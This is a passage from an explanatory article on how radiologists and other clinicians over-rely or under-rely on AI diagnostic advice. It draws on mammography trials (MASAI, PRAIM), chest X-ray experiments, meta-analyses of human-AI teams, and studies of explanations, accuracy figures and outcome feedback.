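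The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would presumably have surfaced at a later screening or never. Detecting them raised the trial's sensitivity whether or not they were dangerous. Finding dangerous cancers sooner may save lives, but any women whose cancers would never have caused trouble were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers.

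### How screening can improve when readers follow wrong advice

MASAI does not contradict the experiments, because it didn't measure how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes. They may have done so fairly often. The effect on the screening programme depends on how common those mistakes are and how much the AI helps the rest of the time.

Suppose that 1,000 screened women have cancer and the AI flags 850 of them. Without AI, radiologists find 660 of those 850 and 80 of the other 150, for a total of 740. With AI, they find 765 of the 850, but automation bias halves the number they find among the other 150, to 40, for a total of 805. These numbers are invented to resemble MASAI's sensitivities. In this example, a fairly severe automation bias is compatible with a clear improvement overall, although 40 women lose a timely diagnosis while 105 others gain one.

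If the AI missed two-thirds of the cancers, as in Alberdi's test set, and the readers behaved exactly as before, they would find about 614 cancers without AI and 478 with it. Researchers who want to study AI errors have to include many of them in their test sets, which can make a useful aid look harmful.

Being swayed by the AI can even help if the AI is the better reader. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists double-read 758 old mammograms, first without AI and then with it. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. The table shows how well each reading separated these women from the others. For the radiologists, a mammogram counts as flagged if either reader flagged it.

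| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, years earlier | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 84% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists flagged far more women than the original readers had, probably because they gradually noticed that the set contained many cancers. Using the AI moved their sensitivity and specificity closer to its own. After consensus discussions, they missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it.

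In this test, the AI's influence led readers to miss cancers. But the AI had the same specificity as the original screening, where the radiologists were doing their normal job, and a higher sensitivity. Readers whose judgments move closer to the AI's in ordinary screening should therefore find more cancers. This is an inference, since nobody in this study used the AI in ordinary screening, but it is consistent with MASAI.

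The way MASAI used the AI probably helped too. Știrile ProTV quotes Jean-Philippe Masson, head of the French radiologists' federation, as saying that such tools don't really save time, because a radiologist can't sign off a mammogram on the AI's word alone. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial saved time by dropping most second readings, but kept two readers for the women with the highest scores.

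### What the "normal" tag did in Germany

The German PRAIM study shows how the details of the display change what radiologists do. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of mammograms as "normal" because they looked clearly unsuspicious, flagged about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest untagged.

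For each mammogram, radiologists could choose a viewer with AI or their usual one without it. The researchers counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer. They had not expected the AI's output to affect which viewer radiologists chose. But the list of waiting cases already showed which mammograms the AI had tagged "normal", and some radiologists read all of those in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest.

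They had practical reasons. For part of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, which is useful for suspicious cases. These cases also go to a consensus conference, where notes made in different viewers don't display well together.

As a result, the AI group contained too many healthy women. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjusting for the tag and for which radiologists read the mammogram, Eisemann's team estimated rates of 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment changed the recall comparison even more: the AI group had more recalls in the raw figures (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) but slightly fewer after adjustment.

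The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth, but they are less reliable than a randomised trial's. If radiologists also switched viewers when an untagged mammogram looked worrying, adjusting for the tag would not remove all the bias. The researchers used a fake intervention to test for remaining bias and found no sign of it, but the test could have missed an error of about 10% in either direction. A hospital that used its own logs to compare cases read with and without AI could easily reach the wrong conclusion if it made no adjustment.

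The tag may also have affected how carefully radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those without an AI opinion. This could be complacency, or obviously normal mammograms may just take less time to read. The study had no reading times from the other viewer for comparison.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged women in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (23 per 100,000). At the control group's rate, they would have found about 16 more in the AI group. The difference looks like over-reliance on the tag, but the cancer counts are small and unadjusted, and the AI group's radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of tagged women (1.2% against 1.1%), which complacent readers would be unlikely to do.

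Reading the tagged mammograms yielded little in either group. In the AI group, it took 1,905 recalls to find the 20 cancers, or about 95 per cancer. Eisemann's team calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, reading workload would have fallen by 57% and the estimated detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's.

### A prompt that waits for the radiologist's decision

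PRAIM handled the highly suspicious mammograms differently. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing any marks. An alert, which the researchers call the safety net, appeared only if the radiologist called the mammogram normal. It marked the suspicious area and prompted them to review their decision.

In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms met the criterion for the safety net. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, after a radiologist had called the mammogram normal. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 1 alert in 11 ended in a cancer diagnosis, a far higher rate than for the old CAD marks.

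Eisemann's team says these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of many of them, but not all, because every woman had a second reader, who often wasn't using the AI viewer and might have spotted the cancer anyway. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which sometimes never become dangerous.

The timing should protect against some of the problems in the earlier experiments. Radiologists form their first reading before they see the AI's marks, so the marks can't anchor it. A missing mark also can't lead them to dismiss a suspicion, because the safety net activates only after they have called the mammogram normal. Pesapane likewise advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output.

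Kunar tested whether the timing of CAD marks mattered, asking students with no training in mammography to look for cancers pasted into normal mammograms. The students missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were on the screen from the start. They missed 21% when the marks appeared after a first decision, with no increase in false alarms. The benefit came from cases where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was right, students missed more cancers if they saw it late, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. In another experiment, Kunar let students decide whether to see the marks, and they chose to do so only 34% of the time.

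A study of residents also suggests that readers who have already decided rarely change their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents grade 223 breasts, then review them four weeks later with their first grades and the AI's output in front of them. The residents changed 9.7% of their grades, and on the whole these changes were improvements, judged against two experts. The study had no comparison group that took a second look without AI, so some of the changes may not have been due to the AI.

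Having radiologists read a mammogram before they see the computer's output is not enough on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration required this with the old CAD systems, and Alberdi's readers had the same instruction. A safety net may also encourage a less careful first look. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image when they knew that CAD marks would follow. PRAIM's safety net probably did better than CAD because it interrupted radiologists on fewer than 1% of mammograms, and only when they disagreed with the AI.

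Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 safety-net alerts. Some of the women in those cases may have had cancer, in which case the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Eisemann's team planned to check this with two to three years of follow-up.

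## Chest X-rays: radiologists who give correct AI too little weight

Radiologists in the mammography experiments often followed wrong suggestions, but those in a large chest X-ray experiment gave correct ones too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, reports that radiologists became no more accurate on average when they were given an AI that was better than most of them.

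### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The team recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each reading, the radiologists had AI predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, used only the image and produced a probability for each condition. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

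Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. On these, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not significantly reduce their average error. Clinical history reduced that error by 4.0%. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

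The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI improved radiologists' readings when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Extra information should never make an ideal reader worse on average, because they could ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

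### How an ideal reader would combine the evidence

Agarwal's team compared the radiologists with a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easiest to write with odds (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1):

combined odds = (own odds)^d × (AI's likelihood ratio)^b

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI makes this prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1. A reader with b below d gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, which the paper calls automation neglect. The paper estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

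Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who only underweights the AI still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but too little.

The harm comes from a second mistake. The radiologists behaved as though the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, but much of it overlaps because both look at the same X-ray. An ideal reader would consider what the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen.

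Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a hazy patch that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI's estimate is also 50%. If that estimate is based on separate evidence of the same strength, such as a second patch that the radiologist overlooked, the odds should rise again to 4 to 1, or 80%. If it is based only on the same patch, the probability should stay at 50%.

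A radiologist with the estimated weights multiplies the odds by 4^0.26, or about 1.4, in both situations and reaches 59%. That is too low if the evidence is separate and too high if it is shared. Persuading this radiologist to give the AI full weight would raise the answer to 80% in both situations, which would fix the first error but make the second much worse.

Radiologists can even update in the wrong direction. If a radiologist is 80% sure that a condition is present and the AI's prediction from the same patch is only 50%, the radiologist should usually become less sure. But 50% is still above the 20% that the condition's frequency alone would suggest, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of their own reading counts it as evidence for the condition. With the estimated weights, that radiologist moves up to 83%.

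Agarwal's team sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent. The changes below are in percentage points of probability, and a minus sign means less error.

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Ideal reader's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
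| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The actual changes nearly cancel out when weighted by their shares. The ideal reader's error would fall by almost 8 points, from a typical 22, so the radiologists missed a large benefit.

The value of b depends on the model. When the team assumed that radiologists did allow for the overlap, b was 0.53, but that model fitted the data much worse. In both models, radiologists give the AI too little weight.

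Overconfidence may be part of the reason. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on responses to AI recommendations, found that people gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate and less if they were confident in their own first judgment.

### Dividing cases between human and AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, it may be better not to ask them to. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Agarwal's team therefore calculated which cases should go to the AI, to an unaided radiologist, or to a radiologist with AI.

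The best way to divide cases between the AI and radiologists depends on how costly a missed diagnosis is compared with about $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every case to unaided radiologists, the most accurate division made fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per case. The German calculation of what would happen if nobody read the mammograms tagged "normal" uses the same idea of leaving some cases to the AI alone.

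Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol have since argued that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three ways to divide the work. The AI can prepare the case before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist can read first and have the AI write the report, or each can take different cases. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to pilot these arrangements before relying on them.

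Accountability is a serious obstacle to dividing cases, because it is unclear who answers for the mistake if the AI wrongly clears an X-ray alone. American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, but only a few may work without a physician reading the image, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies certify such systems for clinical use, in addition to the regulator's safety review. Hospitals would also have to hide the AI's opinion from radiologists in the most difficult cases, which would be hard to defend to a patient whose cancer the AI had suspected.

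Rare findings are a bigger problem for the calculation itself, because it considers only one condition at a time. An AI that rules out airspace opacity has not ruled out a broken rib, so a radiologist may still have to read the X-ray, which would remove the saving. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, cite an emergency department study in which a commercial tool did not cover several common kinds of finding, including surgical material and disease in the central chest.

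Radiologists might also start to see disease more readily under such a system, because they would soon learn that any case sent to them was difficult for the AI. The experiment can't show how large that effect would be.

### Who benefits from the AI

If a hospital could identify the radiologists the AI helps, it might instead give the AI only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined who benefited among 140 of the experiment's participants, across 15 findings. None of the following predicted who benefited: years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, or previous use of AI tools.

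Radiologists' unaided accuracy did not predict how much the AI helped them either. Yu's team measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another. When the researchers used the same patients for both, a strong but spurious link appeared. This is because a radiologist who has an unlucky run of unaided cases looks weak, and will probably do better with the AI even if the AI does nothing.

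The AI's own errors mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which happened in only 371 readings, their error rose by 16.8 points. Radiologists who give the AI too little weight overall can therefore still make serious mistakes by following it when it is wrong.

A newer analysis partly revises Yu's result. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from all 227 radiologists and took into account their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar calibration, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others who were equally accurate. Radiologists who know how often they are wrong can presumably judge better when to follow the AI.

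Neither association helps much in choosing who should have the AI. A difference of one standard deviation in confidence matching was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point. With another common measure of confidence matching, the association could be due to chance.

### When the combination beats the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same problem outside radiology in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

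The result depended heavily on who was better alone. If the people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment in the review used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

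Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it. If it is right, joint reading will probably do worse relative to the AI alone as the AI improves, unless clinicians learn to use the AI better.

Only three of the experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

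In *AutoAnalysis*, an October update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. They found much the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (by 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). Results were better in studies that divided the work between the person and the AI, though those studies may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so we can't tell from most of this research whether the person improved on the AI.

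Some researchers think these averages are too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Agarwal's radiologists saw 50 example predictions before they started, which is very different from using a tool for years.

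Recent imaging studies have had mixed results. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), a chest X-ray study with residents and students, the AI alone outperformed the readers who used it. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), mid-level and senior radiologists using a newer model outperformed both the model alone and unaided senior colleagues. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that eight of 11 radiologists had confidence that matched their accuracy well when they used AI, compared with two without it. These studies are too small to overturn the general pattern, but they show that underuse of AI isn't inevitable.

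### Radiologists who stopped disagreeing

Radiologists' reliance on AI can change a lot over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that was introducing an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off.

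The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. As with drug alerts, the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for such software. If 150 of every 1,000 scans showed a clot, software with those figures would correctly flag 132 and wrongly flag 119. A radiologist who rejected only 12% of the flags would be accepting many false ones. The hospital's product may be much more accurate, in which case 12% could be about right or even too high.

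Patient mortality stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced, which is mildly reassuring. But after years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed greatly, some of these radiologists must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

Short experiments miss how people's behaviour changes as they use algorithmic advice repeatedly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such advice took account of these changes.

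### More CT scans for collapsed lungs

In an online survey by Cırıl and colleagues, 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). For each one, they gave an opinion, then saw the same X-ray with a commercial AI's output and said whether they would order a CT scan. The researchers had expected the AI to reduce CT orders, but the share of responses in favour of a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

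Much of that rise comes from how the researchers coded the answers. Before the AI appeared, a doctor could choose "yes", "no", or "not sure, I would order a CT". The researchers counted every "yes" as not ordering a scan, although some of those doctors would have ordered one. After the AI appeared, the researchers asked about the scan directly. About 30% of the pairs of answers were also inconsistent, and without those pairs the rate rose from 11.5% to 16.7%.

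The AI was right about all 20 X-rays, so the study can show whether doctors use correct advice but not how they respond to the AI's mistakes. Doctors initially answered "no" in 339 readings of subtle pneumothoraces, and after seeing the AI's mark they ordered a CT in 211 of these (62%). The other 128 look like under-reliance, but in some of them the doctor may have accepted the AI's diagnosis and thought a scan unnecessary. The survey didn't collect revised diagnoses.

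The effect on a real emergency department depends mostly on patients without a pneumothorax, who would far outnumber those with one. In the full data, the AI raised CT orders for these patients by 5.7 percentage points. With the inconsistent answers excluded, the rise was 0.3 points and could be due to chance. If 10 of every 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, the first estimate would mean about 56 extra CT scans of patients without one, and the second about 3. False alarms from the AI would add to either number.

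## Whether explanations, accuracy figures and feedback help clinicians spot wrong advice

Neither the radiologists who ignored correct predictions nor those who followed wrong ones could tell which predictions to trust. Showing them why the software reached its answer could help them reject advice based on bad reasons. The FDA has asked developers to make their software's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Software could also display how often it is right, or clinicians could learn its weaknesses from their patients' outcomes.

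### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested explanations in a 2023 trial published in JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states for an online study. According to The Hospitalist, each participant reviewed vignettes of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

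The first two patients came without AI advice, to establish a baseline. For the next six, an AI rated how likely each of the three conditions was. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the team had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

The team randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each rating, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that shows which areas the model used. The other 231 saw only the ratings. With the biased models, the heat map highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, such as the low-density bones of elderly patients.

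Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows how far it rose or fell, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. They raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points when the model was biased and 1.5 when it was sound. If clinicians had been using them to catch bad reasoning, the gain should have been far larger with the biased model.

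Most of the loss came from lower specificity, so the biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have. Without heat maps, a model that was sound for four patients in five and biased for the fifth would leave clinicians no more accurate than they were on their own. People over 80 could easily make up a fifth of the patients on some wards.

The participants were younger than average for their profession and were answering a web survey, with nobody's health at stake. They might have examined a real patient's X-ray more carefully. But they also had fewer interruptions than they would on a ward, and Jabbour had expected the highlights to be so obviously wrong that anyone would notice.

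### Whether better explanations would have worked

Some of the clinicians may not have understood the heat maps. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A doctor who sees coloured ribs might conclude that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, or might ignore the overlay as slightly inaccurate. Training could help clinicians interpret the heat maps.

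Heat maps can't reveal some errors because they show which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how the model interpreted them. If a model mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, the map highlights the same hazy patch it would highlight if the patient did have pneumonia. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that such techniques don't let a physician verify the prediction.

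Heat maps have not improved specialists' accuracy much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies and rated only 8 as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could be due to chance.

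Other kinds of explanation may be no better. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed sore throats with an AI that came with one of three kinds of supporting information: figures on its performance, the contribution of each feature of the case, or an explanation by example. All three groups did far better with the AI than with a standard clinical rule, but average sensitivity barely differed between the groups, at 60% to 62%.

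Some explanations change people's minds, which helps only when the advice is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students and found that explanations made the students more accurate when the algorithm was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong AI advice swayed medical students more than experienced primary care physicians. Xu, one of the researchers, thinks experts check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced reader it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". If Xu is right, an explanation that helps a consultant spot wrong advice could mislead a student, who needs that help more.

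*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review of 45 studies, describes the results of research on AI advice as mixed, often for unclear reasons. It concludes that explanations can increase trust, including trust in incorrect recommendations, and that this can worsen performance. Experienced clinicians seem to gain less from AI than novices do, though not in every study.

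Explanations may help when they make advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit, in which people check an explanation if doing so takes little effort compared with the alternatives. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than working it out unaided. A heat map on a chest X-ray doesn't save that effort, because the doctor still has to read the X-ray. But if the explanation is that the patient's creatinine has doubled since Monday, the doctor can look up the two results in seconds.

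Showing clinicians the evidence might therefore work better than showing them reasons. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. The workers overwhelmingly named the source documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. These workers were laypeople who had up to five minutes per claim and could open the documents with one click. Doctors seldom have that much time or such easy access. In an earlier study that Warren's team cites, people opened at least one of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

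The ideal explanation for Jabbour's biased model would have been that the pneumonia rating was high mainly because of the patient's age. Most clinicians would probably have seen the problem. But a developer who could write that explanation would already know about the bias and should fix the model before any clinician uses it. Explanations may be more useful to software testers, who can look for patterns across thousands of patients, than to a doctor who sees one heat map at a time. Jabbour's first recommendation is to check models carefully for bias before hospitals deploy them.

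### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 80 and for 50% of those over 80. If 200 of 1,000 patients are over 80, it is right in 720 + 100 = 820 cases, or 82%. A doctor who reads "82% accurate" beside each rating will trust the model far too much for an 85-year-old and slightly too little for patients under 80. The overall figure is the same for every patient, so it can't help a doctor decide which ratings to reject, but the 50% figure for patients over 80 could.

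In a study of 272 people, stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but stating its accuracy on similar past cases did. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on this result to recommend that designers of clinical software provide such case-specific information.

None of this was tested on clinicians. The participants in the original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. They looked at details such as a person's education, job and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each made 40 guesses after 10 practice rounds, and found out after every guess whether it was right. The AI was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases.

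To produce the case-specific figure, Behzad's team trained a second, simpler model to predict when the first would be wrong. This model grouped people with similar characteristics, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group beside its overall accuracy of 80%. The second model was only 66% accurate.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
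| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly higher than the AI, which would have scored 80% on its own, so their own judgement added something. But the differences were small. Showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases raised scores by 1.9 points compared with showing its overall accuracy, which is less than one answer in 40. Ordinary confidence scores, which are much easier to produce, did at least as well.

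Gurney and colleagues say that the figure for similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't really support this. For four of the AI's eight errors, Behzad's team chose cases where the displayed figure was misleadingly high. In those cases, the odds that participants followed the AI were about 1.9 times as high with the similar-cases figure as with the prediction alone, and 2.8 times as high with a confidence score. The similar-cases figure therefore misled people less than the confidence score, though the difference could be chance. In the other four errors, where the figure was suitably low, both displays made people less likely to follow the AI. People used the figures sensibly, so how well they did depended on whether the figures were right.

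*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* gives some evidence that an AI's confidence in a particular case is informative. It compared physicians and an AI on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Physicians were more accurate than the AI on cases where it was unsure, and the AI was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. Having the AI read first and pass uncertain cases to physicians gave the best results, better than either alone. This strategy uses the AI's confidence to decide who reads the X-ray, as Agarwal's team proposed. The study doesn't show that a physician would make good use of a confidence score on the screen.

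Confidence scores are a poor guide to errors in cases like Jabbour's, because a model that has learned to link old age with pneumonia will give high confidence scores to wrong diagnoses in old people. A record of the model's accuracy on similar past patients could expose the problem, but only if someone had established the true diagnoses and grouped the patients by age. The groups also have to be large. If the model was right for 10 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

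### What physicians learn from outcomes

Gurney and colleagues also suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure to it. Doctors see what happens to many of their patients, so a few months of bad advice might teach them to distrust the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn this way, with discouraging results.

In each of two online experiments, physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients who had a made-up disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

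The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had, so the correct rating was the difference, 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
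|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the group the AI had labelled sensitive. If the first experiment's pattern held in a real hospital, many patients would not get a drug that works.

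In the first experiment, it was hard to spot that the AI was wrong. On average, a physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. About 19 of the "high" patients and 14 of the "low" ones would then recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would have thought the AI was right, although more "high" patients recovered only because the physician had followed the AI and treated more of them. To notice the error, the physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, while seeing the cases one at a time in random order.

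The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because recoveries were equally common in both groups whatever the physicians did. On average, they left about 19 of the "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered without the drug. Yet they rated the useless drug at 47 for this group. In both experiments, the ratings for the "high" group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered without the drug. This mistake has nothing to do with AI, so only the gap between the two groups' ratings is evidence of over-reliance.

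Physicians who thought the AI reliable, or who liked AI in general, were no more influenced by the labels than other physicians were, though the team measured this only in the first experiment. The scoping review, by contrast, found that prior attitudes did affect whether clinicians accepted advice. Perhaps attitudes matter less when the label is the only information about a patient.

That is also the main reason not to read too much into the result. A doctor in practice would know the patient's history, other illnesses and test results, and might have noticed that the labels made no medical sense. The participants were self-declared physicians on a survey website, and Vinas's team didn't tell them whether the AI had been validated or was still experimental. Following its advice was a reasonable place to start, especially for people trained to follow protocols. However, the task was easier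 than practice in one respect, because feedback on a ward may come weeks later or never, and doctors rarely see 60 similar patients in one sitting.

A hospital would be unwise to rely on its doctors to notice a bad classification from experience. It could instead have an analyst compare treated patients across the AI's categories, which is a simple calculation for someone with all the records.

### Making people think before they see the advice

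Explanations, accuracy figures and outcomes help only people who think about them. Cognitive forcing uses designs meant to make the user think before or while seeing the advice. Medicine had versions of it before AI, such as checklists and the diagnostic time-out, a deliberate pause to reconsider.

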